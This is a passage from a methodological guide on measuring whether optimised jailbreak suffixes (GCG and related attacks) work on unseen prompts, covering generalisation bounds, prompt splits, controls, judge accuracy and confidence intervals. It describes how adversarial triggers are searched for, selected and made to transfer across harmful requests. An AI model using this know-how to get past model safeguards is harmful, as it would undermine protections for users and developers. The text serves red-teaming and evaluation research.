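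Both experiments used Mistral, which is unusually easy to attack. Suffixes worked on new prompts less than 1% of the time on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, and 5.3% of the time on Qwen-1.5-14B. On Mistral, even ten optimisation steps, which can replace at most ten tokens, gave a 30% success rate. A test without any suffix would show how much of that 30% is due to the suffix.

### How large could the gap be?

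Statistical theory can limit how far a result on search prompts may mislead. Suppose that the n search prompts are independent random draws from the population of interest. For one trigger, fixed before anyone draws the prompts, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its success rate on them exceeds its universality by ε or more:

P(excess ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With 25 prompts, the excess is below 0.24, or 24 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

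This does not apply to a trigger from a search, because the search picks a string precisely for doing well on those prompts. A guarantee for whichever string the search picks has to cover every possible string at once. With 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰ strings, or about e²⁰⁷. The union bound adds up their separate chances of misleading:

P(excess ≥ ε for at least one trigger) ≤ e²⁰⁷ × exp(−2nε²)

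Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives, with the exponent to one decimal place:

ε = √[(207.5 + ln 20) / 2n]

For 25 prompts, the limit is √(210.5 / 50), or about 2.05. This rules out nothing, because success rates lie between 0 and 1 and so can't differ by more than 1. The table gives the limit for other numbers of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Limit for a trigger chosen on these prompts | Limit for a trigger fixed beforehand |
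|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.05 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| 520 (all harmful instructions in AdvBench) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10,500 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The right-hand column also applies to held-out prompts, since the final trigger is fixed before it is tested on them. Testing on 100 held-out prompts therefore gives as strong a guarantee as using about 7,000 search prompts.

### Why observed gaps can still be small

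The union bound allows for the worst case, in which some string works on exactly the 25 search prompts and nothing else. A 20-token string has room for this, because it can carry about 299 bits of information and a list of successes and failures on 25 prompts needs only 25. But nothing suggests that models respond to nonsense strings so selectively. GCG also tries few of the possible strings, at most 256,000 in a run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each. If a list of that length were fixed in advance, the limit for 25 prompts would still be 0.56. This smaller figure is only an illustration, because GCG's candidates depend on the search prompts. Successive candidates differ by a single token and probably succeed on mostly the same prompts, so the search has fewer chances of a lucky fit than the number of candidates suggests.

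PAC-Bayes theory makes part of this argument precise. Instead of treating all strings alike, it gives each string t a prior probability P(t) before seeing any data, and the limit depends on the prior probability of the string that the search finds:

ε = √[(ln(1/P(t)) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

Here δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 0.05. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) takes the prior from a language model and applies this formula to text prompts for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to descriptions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a greedy search found prompts with an error of 2.3% on the search images and 2.8% on new ones. The formula guaranteed an error of at most 6.3%, or 12.8% if the prior weighted all strings equally. With only 20 images per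 class, the prompts overfit more, with an error of 2.0% on the search images and 13.8% on new ones, and the guarantee rose to 63.4%.

In the same paper, Akinwande and colleagues directly tested whether prompts memorise their search data by replacing some of the image labels with random ones. Accuracy on the search images and the test images fell together. A prompt that could memorise arbitrary answers would have kept its accuracy on the search images. Short strings apparently memorise far less than they theoretically could, at least in image classification.

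These guarantees do not extend to typical triggers, because a nonsense suffix is very improbable under a language model. If the prior gives each of its tokens a probability of 1 in 32,000, ln(1/P(t)) is 207 again, and the advantage over the union bound disappears. With 25 search prompts, guaranteeing even a gap below 0.5 would require a prior probability of about 1 in 57 for the whole trigger, which is unrealistic for 20 tokens of nonsense.

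Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, proved upper limits on error that were below 100% using at most 160 examples, but only for short, natural prompts. They searched for instructions that make a Gemini model detect hate speech, using a prior that took the task into account. The question "Is this hate speech?" had an error of 13.1% on the search data and 11.2% on test data. Its guaranteed upper limit was 46.8%, about four times the test error. A much longer instruction, optimised for accuracy alone, had the lowest error on the search data (8.7%) but a higher one on test data (14.1%), and its upper limit was above 100%. The differences in test error are only a few points, but the pattern is what overfitting would produce. Theory doesn't guarantee a small gap between search and test error for nonsense triggers, so researchers have to measure it each time.

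### Choosing on validation prompts, not by loss

GCG usually keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun compared this with keeping the best suffix from every step. They searched on 25 requests and tested on 30 others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 23% of the test requests, while at least one of the saved suffixes succeeded on 83%. On another 100 requests, the lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 39%, and at least one from a pool of 257 succeeded on 94%. A follow-up, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), summarises the finding by saying that a low loss is neither sufficient nor necessary for a jailbreak.

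The 83% and 94% allow a different suffix for each request, so they are not success rates for a single trigger. Loss was still useful for choosing a suffix from the pool of 257. On average, about 30 of the suffixes worked on each request that the pool could unlock, so a suffix drawn at random would have worked on about 11% of the 100 requests. The lowest-loss suffix did more than three times as well. The best single suffix in the pool must have a success rate between 39% and 94%, and finding it would require testing each suffix directly on prompts outside the search.

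Ben-Tov and colleagues compared ten plain GCG suffixes, each optimised on one instruction, with one suffix optimised on all ten. Across three repetitions, about a third of the single-instruction suffixes beat the joint one on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, but none did on Gemma2-2B. This suggests that choosing carefully among single-instruction suffixes could make up for the narrower search on some models but not on others.

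A tester can make the choice as follows:

1. Save the current suffix at regular intervals, for example every 25 steps, along with its loss.
2. Generate full replies to a set of validation prompts with each saved suffix, and score them with the judge that the final test will use.
3. Keep the suffix with the highest validation success rate, and test it once on the held-out prompts.

A run of 500 steps gives 20 saved suffixes this way, so testing each on 50 validation prompts takes only 1,000 replies. Choosing among them is also much less prone to overfitting than the search. For 20 candidates and 50 prompts, the union bound limits the gap to 0.24, compared with 0.17 for a single fixed trigger. The chosen suffix's validation rate will still be somewhat too high on average, so the final test needs a third set of prompts.

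Testing on new prompts shows whether the trigger has overfitted to the search prompts, and judging full replies shows whether it produces only the intended opening without the content that should follow. To check for overfitting to the source model as well, the tester can run the validation prompts on a second model that is neither a source nor the intended target.

Stopping when the loss levels off does not serve the same purpose. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* uses "early stopping" for a rule that ends a stage of the search when the best loss has barely changed for 250 steps. This saves computation, but in the run that Zou and colleagues tracked, transfer was already declining while the loss flattened. Stopping early is not always better, either, since success on Mistral-7B rose slightly up to 500 steps. Validation prompts let a tester see which pattern a particular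 run follows.

Saved suffixes are also useful to later researchers. Ben-Tov and colleagues released intermediate suffixes with the model's replies and harmfulness scores. *SALSA* (2026) drew 1,686 distinct suffixes from that collection, and points out that the scores let researchers select suffixes by measured effect instead of assuming they work. A tester who saves intermediate suffixes can also report the held-out success rates of both the lowest-loss suffix and the one chosen by validation, which would show how much choosing by validation improved the success rate.

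## Building a set of prompts the trigger has not seen

A held-out test measures universality only if its prompts represent the population named in the claim, and only if they had no influence on the search or on the choice of the final trigger. A tester can meet both conditions in five steps:

1. Name the population of prompts.
2. Find near-duplicates and group them.
3. Divide the groups into search, validation and held-out prompts.
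4. Freeze the split before the search begins.
5. Test the final trigger once on the held-out prompts.

### Naming the population

Zou and colleagues described the ultimate goal of a universal attack as a suffix that makes a model respond affirmatively to any instruction. No finite list can represent every instruction, so a testable claim has to be narrower. It might cover one-sentence requests in English for harmful text, on a stated set of subjects, with no system prompt and with the trigger at the end of the message. A tester can later change one condition at a time to see whether the trigger still works.

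The claim should also state the mix of prompts, because success can vary widely between types of prompt in the same collection. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods, including the multi-prompt version of GCG, against up to 33 models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this version of GCG succeeded on 20% of standard requests, 43% of requests that come with a background text, and 2% of requests for copyrighted text. The collection has 200, 100 and 100 of these respectively, so the overall rate was 21%. A collection of only requests with background texts would have given about twice that rate. The 2% is low partly because the judge for those requests is stricter and requires the reply to contain the copyrighted text itself.

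The subject that is easiest to attack also differs between models. It was misinformation for Llama 2 and the GPT models, but chemical and biological weapons and drugs for Baichuan 2 and Starling. If a report gives the attack success rate for each category, readers can recalculate the average for the mix of categories they care about.

### Grouping near-duplicates

AdvBench has 520 instructions, but Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 unique behaviours in it, so each behaviour appears about nine times on average. They compared instructions both manually and automatically, and merged those that ask for the same thing in different words. The best-known example of this repetition is the 25 instructions containing the word "bomb".

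A random split puts some of these rephrasings in the search set and others in the test set. Suppose each of the 58 behaviours had exactly nine phrasings and a search used 25 prompts drawn at random. The chance that none of a remaining prompt's eight rephrasings is in the search set is about (1 − 25/521)⁸, or 67%. About a third of the supposedly unseen prompts would therefore repeat a behaviour from the search.

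An invented example shows how this can distort a result:

| Held-out prompts | Number | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates of search prompts | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| New prompts | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| All | 100 | 68% | 68 |

The paper would report a success rate of 68%, but the rate on new prompts is 50%. If the trigger worked on 95% of the search prompts, the generalisation gap would appear to be 27 points instead of 45.

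The calculation also works in reverse. If a share d of the held-out prompts are near-duplicates, with success rate a, and the reported rate is r, then the rate on new prompts is:

b = (r − d × a) / (1 − d)

Readers can use this to see how much of a published result could come from repetition. Zou and colleagues reported 84% on 100 held-out AdvBench prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even if a third of those prompts were rephrasings and the suffix worked on all of them, it still worked on 76% of the rest, so repetition can't explain most of that result. Under the same assumptions, a reported rate of 40% could mean a rate of only 10% on new prompts.

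To find near-duplicates, a program can compare every pair of prompts for similarity in meaning and flag the closest pairs. Someone should then read the flagged pairs, since two requests can share a topic without asking for the same thing. All phrasings of one behaviour should go into the same set or, more simply, only one phrasing should be kept. Keeping one phrasing of each behaviour leaves AdvBench with 58 prompts, which is too few for most purposes, because a search on 25 of them leaves only 33 for validation and the final test.

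Meade and colleagues used a subset of 50 AdvBench instructions curated by Anay Mehrotra and colleagues. They drew 25 at random for all their searches and kept the other 25 as unseen prompts. Using the curated subset reduces repetition, but this split leaves no validation prompts, and each held-out prompt accounts for 4 percentage points. Small subsets are still common. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses 50 AdvBench instructions for most of its experiments and all 520 for broader coverage.

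### Splitting, freezing and testing once

With 200 distinct requests, a tester might use 25 for the search, 50 for validation and 125 for the final test. Drawing requests at random within each category keeps the mix of categories similar in all three sets. Taking rows in file order is riskier, because neighbouring rows may resemble one another.

Some benchmarks are already split into tasks for tuning and tasks for testing. *AgentHarm* (2024), a set of 440 tasks for testing AI agents that use software tools, has 44 validation tasks, 264 public test tasks and 132 private ones. Its rules reserve the validation tasks for tuning and the public test tasks for a final evaluation. The private tasks guard against contamination, which is the use of test material in training a model or developing an attack. A large difference between public and private results would be a warning sign of contamination.

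Freezing the split means recording which prompts are in each set before the first search and keeping the held-out prompts in a file that the search program does not read. Researchers can publish the split without printing any harmful requests. For example, *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) names a public benchmark file and the random seed it used to draw 50 of the 400 requests, so anyone can reconstruct the sample.

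A tester who adjusts the search after a poor held-out result and then retests on the same prompts has turned them into validation prompts. The same happens when a tester tries several triggers on them and reports only the best. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the 2025 version of their paper, Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated part of Zou and colleagues' experiment. They optimised three triggers on 25 random AdvBench instructions, tested them on 388 others, and reported the highest of the three rates for each model. The highest rate was enough to check whether they could reproduce the earlier results, but it describes the best of three searches, picked using the held-out prompts. For their main results, they report the average and show each trigger separately.

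Information can also leak through the judge. If a search repeatedly uses a judge to score its candidates, it may find strings that exploit the judge's mistakes, and the same judge will then overrate them in the final test. Mazeika and colleagues therefore provide a second judge for use during searches, built on a different underlying model and trained on half the data, and forbid optimising against the main one. Using the final judge only to choose among a few saved suffixes carries much less risk.

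### HarmBench and JailbreakBench as prompt sets

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are two widely used alternatives to AdvBench. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) noted in *JailbreakBench* that many earlier collections contain duplicates or requests that no model could fulfil. They assembled 100 distinct requests that a model can answer in text, and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic to check whether models refuse too much.

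| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510 (400 text only, 110 with an image) | 100 |
| Categories | 7 subjects | 10, based on OpenAI's usage policies |
| Official split | 100 validation, 410 test | None |
| Links to earlier collections | 200 standard requests modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition | 18 requests from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and the same competition |

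HarmBench's rules forbid tuning an attack method on the test requests or on others with the same meaning, but this mainly restricts how the method is developed. In the standard procedure, the attack still receives each test request and produces inputs for it, so GCG optimises its strings on the same requests used to score it. The HarmBench figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat are therefore not evidence that a trigger works on requests it was not optimised on.

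To measure universality with HarmBench, a tester has to use the split differently. The tester could use 25 of the 80 text requests in the official validation set to search for a trigger and the other 55 for validation, then try the final trigger on all or some of the 320 text requests in the test set. *StructTransform* (2025), for example, uses only the 159 standard requests from the test set.

JailbreakBench records the source of each request, which makes overlap easier to remove. If the search used AdvBench, the tester should drop the 18 requests taken from it. Some of the 27 from HarmBench and the Trojan Detection Challenge may also resemble AdvBench instructions, so the 55 original requests are the safest choice. The tester should still check those for near-duplicates, because two people can independently write nearly the same request.

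Both collections remain in use. *When Skills Meet Safety* uses all 400 of HarmBench's text requests for one set of measurements and its sample of 50 for another. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* repeats some of its experiments on JailbreakBench and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 instructions, to check whether the effects are specific to AdvBench.

The collections also differ in how much harm an answer could do. One of HarmBench's creators spent ten minutes trying to find answers on Google to 20 requests from each of three sets, and found them for 50% of the AdvBench requests, 55% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, and none of the HarmBench requests that come with background text. A trigger that works throughout AdvBench may therefore give an attacker little that a search engine would not.

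Some bug bounties define universality by a fixed list of questions, such as the ten in OpenAI's 2025 bounty on biological safety. If participants can read the questions, or learn which answers passed while they are still revising the prompt, the questions serve as search prompts. A prompt that succeeds on all ten shows that the safeguards failed on questions the developer considers important, but not how often it would work on other questions. An organiser could measure this by keeping further questions secret until participants have submitted their final prompts.

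### From near to far

Held-out prompts can differ from the search prompts in several ways. The table lists the tests roughly in order of distance from the search prompts, with the conclusion that success in each would support for the model tested.

| Held-out prompts | Conclusion if the trigger works |
|---|---|
| Other requests from the same list | It works on requests of the kind that the list contains, possibly including rephrasings |
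| Distinct requests from the same categories | It does not depend on the particular requests in the search |
| Requests from new categories | It does not depend on the subjects in the search |
| Requests from a new benchmark | It does not depend on one collection's style and selection |
| Much longer or shorter requests | It tolerates changes in length |
| Requests in another language | It is not limited to the language of the search |
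| The same requests with another chat template or system prompt | It does not depend on the exact text around the user's message |
| The same requests with the trigger in another position | It does not have to be where the search placed it |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. A distant benchmark may contain easy requests, and a trigger may fail when only the system prompt changes.

#### The same list

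Dotsinski and Eustratiadis optimised each of their universal attacks on the first 25 rows of AdvBench and tested it on the next 100, which they call a validation set. They also tested the same suffixes on all 495 rows not used in the search. Each attack's two success rates differed by only a few percentage points. Uniform failure can't explain this agreement, because the number of successes on the 100 rows ranged from 1 to at least 71.

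The larger test is not fully independent of the smaller one, because its 495 rows include the original 100. A difference of 4 points between the two published rates would mean a difference of 5 between the 100 rows and the other 395. Many of the extra rows also repeat similar requests, since AdvBench's 520 rows cover only about 58 behaviours. The comparison is good evidence that 100 rows can represent the rest of AdvBench, but it doesn't show whether the triggers work on other kinds of request.

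#### The same categories and new ones

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis by Batuhan Akar at ETH Zürich, uses two splits of a collection of harmful requests. The breadth split has 22 search prompts, one from each of 22 categories, and 22 new prompts chosen in the same way. The depth split has 20 search prompts from four categories, 20 new prompts from the same four, and 20 from four other categories. Only the depth split can test a trigger on new categories, because the breadth search covers all 22.

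The search swaps tokens as GCG does, but its loss measures how closely the suffix reproduces the internal effect of steering the model away from refusal. The table gives success rates according to the HarmBench judge, with one suffix per model for each split. The last row pools the three models.

| Model | Breadth: search prompts | Breadth: new prompts | Depth: search prompts | Depth: new prompts, same categories | Depth: new categories |
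|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.5% | 31.8% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.5% | 59.1% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% | 36.4% | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| All three | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.3% | 45.0% | 38.3% |

In the breadth split on Gemma, the suffixes succeeded on 10 of 22 prompts in one set and 7 of 22 in the other, a gap of almost 14 points but only three prompts. Qwen has a three-prompt gap in the opposite direction. Across all three models, the suffixes succeeded on 28 of 66 prompts in each set, so this split gives no sign of overfitting.

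In the depth split, the pooled rate falls with distance, from 29 successes in 60 to 27 and then 23. A trigger that depends slightly on subject matter could explain this pattern, but so could chance or harder requests in the new categories. Akar acknowledges that the prompt sets are small and that most runs use a single random seed. Testing the new categories without the suffix would help show whether their requests are harder.

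The depth split does show that the suffixes have some effect on new categories. With a suffix, the models complied with 38.3% of prompts from new categories, well above the 4.5% to 13.6% of breadth prompts they complied with without one. The thesis also shows a clearer generalisation gap for a harmless behaviour. Suffixes that made the same three models answer in German worked on 56 of 60 search prompts (93%) and 75 of 90 new ones (83%).

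#### New benchmarks

A new benchmark changes subject, wording and difficulty all at once, so if a trigger fails there, the tester can't tell which change caused the failure. A success can also mislead, because models give some harmful replies without a trigger. Meade and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B did so for 8% of their AdvBench instructions, 35% of MaliciousInstruct and 2.5% of a set on controversial topics. The tester should therefore compare benchmarks by lift (how much the trigger raises the success rate), not by raw success rate.

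#### Length, language, template and position

Meade and colleagues pointed out that the instructions in all five of their benchmarks are similar in length, so triggers may transfer less well to longer ones. HarmBench's requests with background texts are longer, but they also differ in content. A cleaner test would embed the same held-out requests in long passages of harmless text and compare the results with and without it.

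Translating the same held-out requests would also isolate the effect of language, if the judge can grade the replies correctly. HarmBench's criteria count a reply as a success only if it is in English or an English speaker could easily recognise it as one. A judge following them could mark a harmful reply in another language as a failure.

Chat templates differ in the text they place between a trigger suffix and the reply. Qwen3's template, as Akar used it, inserts an empty reasoning block there. A trigger optimised with one template may therefore be followed by different text when someone uses the model through other software. Testers should record the template and system prompt along with the trigger.

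Moving a trigger can change its tokens. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that ".json" may be one token in one context but two when it follows a space. They discarded candidate suffixes whose tokens changed when the full prompt was converted to text and back. A trigger that passes this check at the end of a message can still split into different tokens at the start. If a trigger fails in a new position, the tester should compare its tokens in both places before concluding that the position itself caused the failure.

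## Scoring the test and stating the uncertainty

If a trigger succeeds on 60 of 100 held-out prompts, some of those successes may have nothing to do with the trigger itself. The model may comply with a few of the prompts anyway, any extra text may have the same effect, or the judge may count some failures as successes. Chance can also raise the figure, through the selection of prompts or the search that produced the trigger.

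### Controls

Running the same prompts without the trigger gives the baseline for lift. A random or neutral string with as many tokens as the trigger shows whether any added text of that length has the same effect. A plain request for compliance, such as an instruction to answer directly, shows whether the optimised trigger works better than asking. This last control matters most for harmless behaviours. A suffix that makes a model answer in German, for example, is of little interest if a request for German works as well.

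*FlipJev*, the attack on a model that makes decisions about documents, used an unusually full set of controls:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result with the control | Result with the triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | The model errs anyway | 0 of 264 decisions reversed | 114 of 264 |
| Short neutral note | Any added text is enough | 0 of 264 reversed | 114 of 264 |
| Neutral filler of equal length, in records of AI agents' actions | Length is enough | Harm score fell by more than 0.05 on at most 2 of 30 records | On all 30 |
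| Five stock commands to give the wrong answer | Asking is enough | 0 of 1,620 attempts succeeded | 114 of 264 on nine of the eleven datasets |
| Text from which the search started, on emails | The search added nothing | 2 of 30 reversed | 14 of 30 |

The zero in the first row was almost guaranteed, because the attack targeted only documents the model had already classified correctly and confidently. The neutral note and the stock commands are therefore more informative. *FlipJev* also tested altered versions of the triggers, and none reversed more than 4% of the decisions, so the effect depends on the particular words and their order.

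### Lift from paired replies

Each prompt in such a test has two outcomes, one with the trigger and one without. An invented example with 100 prompts shows why a tester should keep them paired:

| | Refuses with the trigger | Complies with the trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses without it | 38 | 42 | 80 |
| Complies without it | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The raw success rate is 60%, but the model complied with 18 of those 60 prompts even without the trigger. The lift is 40 points, because 42 responses changed from refusal to compliance and 2 changed from compliance to refusal. A third option is to count only the prompts that the model refuses without the trigger, as Ball and colleagues did in their charts of successful transfers. On that count, the trigger succeeds on 42 of 80 prompts, or 52.5%. All three figures are correct, so anyone reporting a result has to say which one they are using.

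Lift is also limited by how often a model gives harmful replies without a trigger. Meade and colleagues found that the open model Lima-7B did so for 76% of their AdvBench instructions, so no trigger could have a lift above 24 points on that set.

Meade and colleagues set negative lift to zero, which hides any added caution and biases averages upwards. For example, if three useless triggers happen to give lifts of +8, 0 and −8 points, their average is zero, but setting the negative lift to zero raises it to 2.7. This bias doesn't affect the paper's finding of zero average transfer to three of its models, because those models gave no harmful replies to the AdvBench instructions without a trigger, so their lift could not be negative. It could affect the result for Koala-7B, whose baseline rate of harmful replies was 32%.

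### What different judges count

The simplest way to score replies is to check them against a list of refusal phrases and count any reply that contains none of them as a success. This is fast and repeatable, but it can misclassify replies. The list that Zou and colleagues used includes "illegal" and "OpenAI", so a harmful answer containing either word counts as a refusal. A page of nonsense counts as a success if it contains none of the listed phrases.

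In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, the choice of judge changed the generalisation gap as well as the success rate. These are the results for one suffix on Gemma-2-2B, with 22 prompts in each set:

| | Phrase list | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Search prompts | 95.5% | 45.5% |
| Held-out prompts | 63.6% | 31.8% |
| Generalisation gap | 31.8 points | 13.6 points |

On new prompts, a suffix's ability to suppress refusal phrases and its ability to elicit harmful content can fall by different amounts. On Qwen3-1.7B, the phrase list found no refusals in either set of replies, so it could not have revealed any gap between them. Switching from the phrase list to a judge can also reverse a comparison between attacks. With a separate suffix for each prompt, one rival method avoided refusal phrases on all 22 prompts and the thesis's own method did so on 20, but the HarmBench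 judge counted only 1 of the rival's replies as a success, compared with 6 from the thesis's method.

The HarmBench judge is a classifier, a model trained to label replies. Classifiers use different criteria. Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard to label replies as harmful or harmless, and note that they did not check whether harmful replies were useful or relevant to the instruction.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge when given written criteria. Editing the criteria is an easy way to change the definition of success, but commercial models may refuse to score replies. The thesis tried GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, but their safety classifiers made it hard to get scores. A tester who drops the unscored replies may remove the most harmful ones and so underestimate the success rate.

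Human raters need criteria too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, asked people to rate compliance from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful. Under its rules, a reply that tries to help with a harmful request can count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. Another team might reasonably not count that reply, and would then report a different success rate.

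### How far to trust a judge

A judge's precision is the share of replies it marks as successes that really are successes, and its recall is the share of real successes that it finds. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 replies that people had labelled. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% and a recall of 97.4%. Three language models used as judges had a precision of 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

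If 40 of 100 replies are harmful and the judges keep these error rates, the classifier would give a success rate of about 47%, while the language models would give anything from about 3% to 32%. Adding harmless framing around a harmful reply also changed the language models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single refusal sentence at the start was often enough to do so. This matters particularly for triggers because they can produce replies that mix refusal with compliance.

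Both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes false successes but does not restore missed ones, so it would barely help with a judge whose recall is 6%. Precision also depends on how common real successes are, and they may be rarer on held-out prompts than on search prompts. If r is the judge's recall and f is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes, a fuller correction is:

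corrected success rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

If the judge flags 97% of successful attacks (r) and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones (f), a true success rate of 88% on search prompts would be measured as 87%, and a true rate of 20% on held-out prompts as 27%. The measured gap would be 59 points instead of 68. The same judge would have a precision of 99% on the search prompts and 71% on the held-out prompts.

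Ball and colleagues reported much better agreement. They used Llama-3-70B with JailbreakBench's instructions as their judge, and a research assistant checked 2,000 of its labels, drawn equally from four models. The assistant agreed with all but 27 of them (98.65%). If all 27 were failures that the judge had marked as successes, 95% of its success labels would still be correct. If they were all successes that it had missed, about 1.9% of its failure labels would be wrong. In one of the paper's experiments on Llama 3.2, ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded in only 1.4% of tests, so missing successes at the 1.9% rate would mean the true figure was more than double that.

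*A Coin Flip for Safety* reached a far less favourable conclusion. It collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under five attacks, including GCG. On a balanced selection of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This differs from Ball and colleagues' result partly because the paper labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. People agreed with that judge on 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) This selection removes the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the near-chance result applies to difficult replies, while an ordinary test would include many easier ones. It also leaves out harmful replies that the first judge missed.

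Neither result replaces checking the replies from a new test. With one trigger and 100 held-out prompts, a person can read all 100 replies. In a larger test, people should label a random sample of both the successes and the failures, without knowing the automated verdict or whether the prompt included the trigger. Having two people label some of the same replies shows how often people applying the criteria disagree.

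### What an interval says about the gap

Even with a perfect judge, another sample of prompts would give a somewhat different success rate. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates that fit the observed result. For a success rate p on n prompts, its limits at 95% confidence are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Zou and colleagues' suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 22 of the 25 prompts it was optimised on (88%) and 84 of 100 held-out prompts (84%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 70% to 96% and 76% to 90%, so the true gap could be roughly 15 points in either direction. The observed four-point gap is therefore not evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't rule out a moderate amount. The first interval is also calculated as if the suffix had been fixed in advance, although the search selected it for doing well on those 25 prompts.

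The next table can help a tester decide how many held-out prompts to use.

| Held-out prompts | 95% interval if half succeed | Upper limit if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 16% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 7% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 4% |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 2% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 1% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many prompts. The last column applies to claims that a trigger fails completely. A trigger that fails on 20 prompts in a row could still work on about one prompt in six.

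Lift needs its own interval. For paired replies, the margin depends on the prompts whose outcome changed. If b prompts change to compliance and c change to refusal, the approximate 95% margin is:

1.96 × √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n

In the invented example above, b is 42 and c is 2, so the lift is 40 points with a margin of about 10 points. These intervals assume that the prompts are independent draws from the population. Near-duplicate prompts make the intervals too narrow, and the intervals don't account for errors by the judge.

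### The best of several

Reporting only the best result from several triggers overstates the success rate on average, even when all the triggers are equally good. Suppose ten triggers each have a true success rate of 50% and a tester tries them on the same 25 prompts. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of 10 points, and the best of ten independent results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner would therefore score about 65% on average, but only about 50% on new prompts. With 100 prompts, the expected best score is about 58%. The tester can remove this inflation by choosing the trigger on validation prompts and reporting its result on held-out ones.

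The inflation is greater if a prompt counts as a success when any of several triggers works on it. For three independent triggers that each succeed on 40% of prompts, the combined rate is:

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

In practice, triggers often succeed on the same vulnerable prompts, which lowers the combined rate. If all three worked on exactly the same prompts, the combined rate would stay at 40%. A reader who sees only a combined rate of 78% can conclude that the average trigger succeeded on between 26% and 78% of the prompts. The combined rate measures how often an attacker who can try every trigger succeeds, not how universal any one trigger is. The same is true of Liao and Sun's figures for a pool of suffixes. Zou and colleagues' ensemble figures for commercial models are also combined rates.

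Sampling several replies to the same input has a similar effect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish a one-shot success rate from a Top-1 rate, which keeps the best of several replies. They liken comparing the two rates to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the standard one by three-year survival. A larger sample would not make that comparison fair.

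The one-shot rate doesn't determine the Top-1 rate. If a trigger always works on 20 of 100 prompts and never on the rest, ten attempts per prompt still give 20%. If it works 20% of the time on every prompt, ten attempts give 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect on 100 prompts from MaliciousInstruct when they raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. The average one-shot rate stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the success probabilities of individual prompts spread over a much wider range.

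*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack several times, each time in a fresh conversation, and reporting a success rate for each attack. *FlipJev* queried each held-out document ten times and counted a success only if most of the queries reversed the decision. With either method, a single lucky reply is not enough to make a trigger look successful.

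The controls must have the same number of attempts as the trigger. A model that complies with each prompt 5% of the time without a trigger will comply at least once in ten attempts on about 40% of prompts. The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one false success on a prompt that the model never answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that can try up to 10,000 variations of each prompt.

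### Prompts, triggers and search runs

If three triggers are each tested on 100 prompts, the 300 results are not independent. An easy prompt may succeed with all three triggers, and a strong trigger may succeed on most of the prompts. Results also vary between search runs, because GCG draws its candidates at random and another run can end with a much better or worse trigger. Suffixes saved at different steps of one run often share most of their tokens, so testing ten of them is not a substitute for testing suffixes from ten separate runs.

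Results varied widely between runs when Meade and colleagues tried to reproduce Zou and colleagues' result for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best of their three triggers succeeded on 59.7% of unseen prompts, but the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. With 100 test prompts, chance in the choice of prompts would account for only about 5 points of that standard deviation. The triggers evidently differed in strength, so the best one may have been much better than the others, but its score is weak evidence of how well a trigger from another search would do. A standard 95% interval for the average of the three runs extends from zero to 87%.

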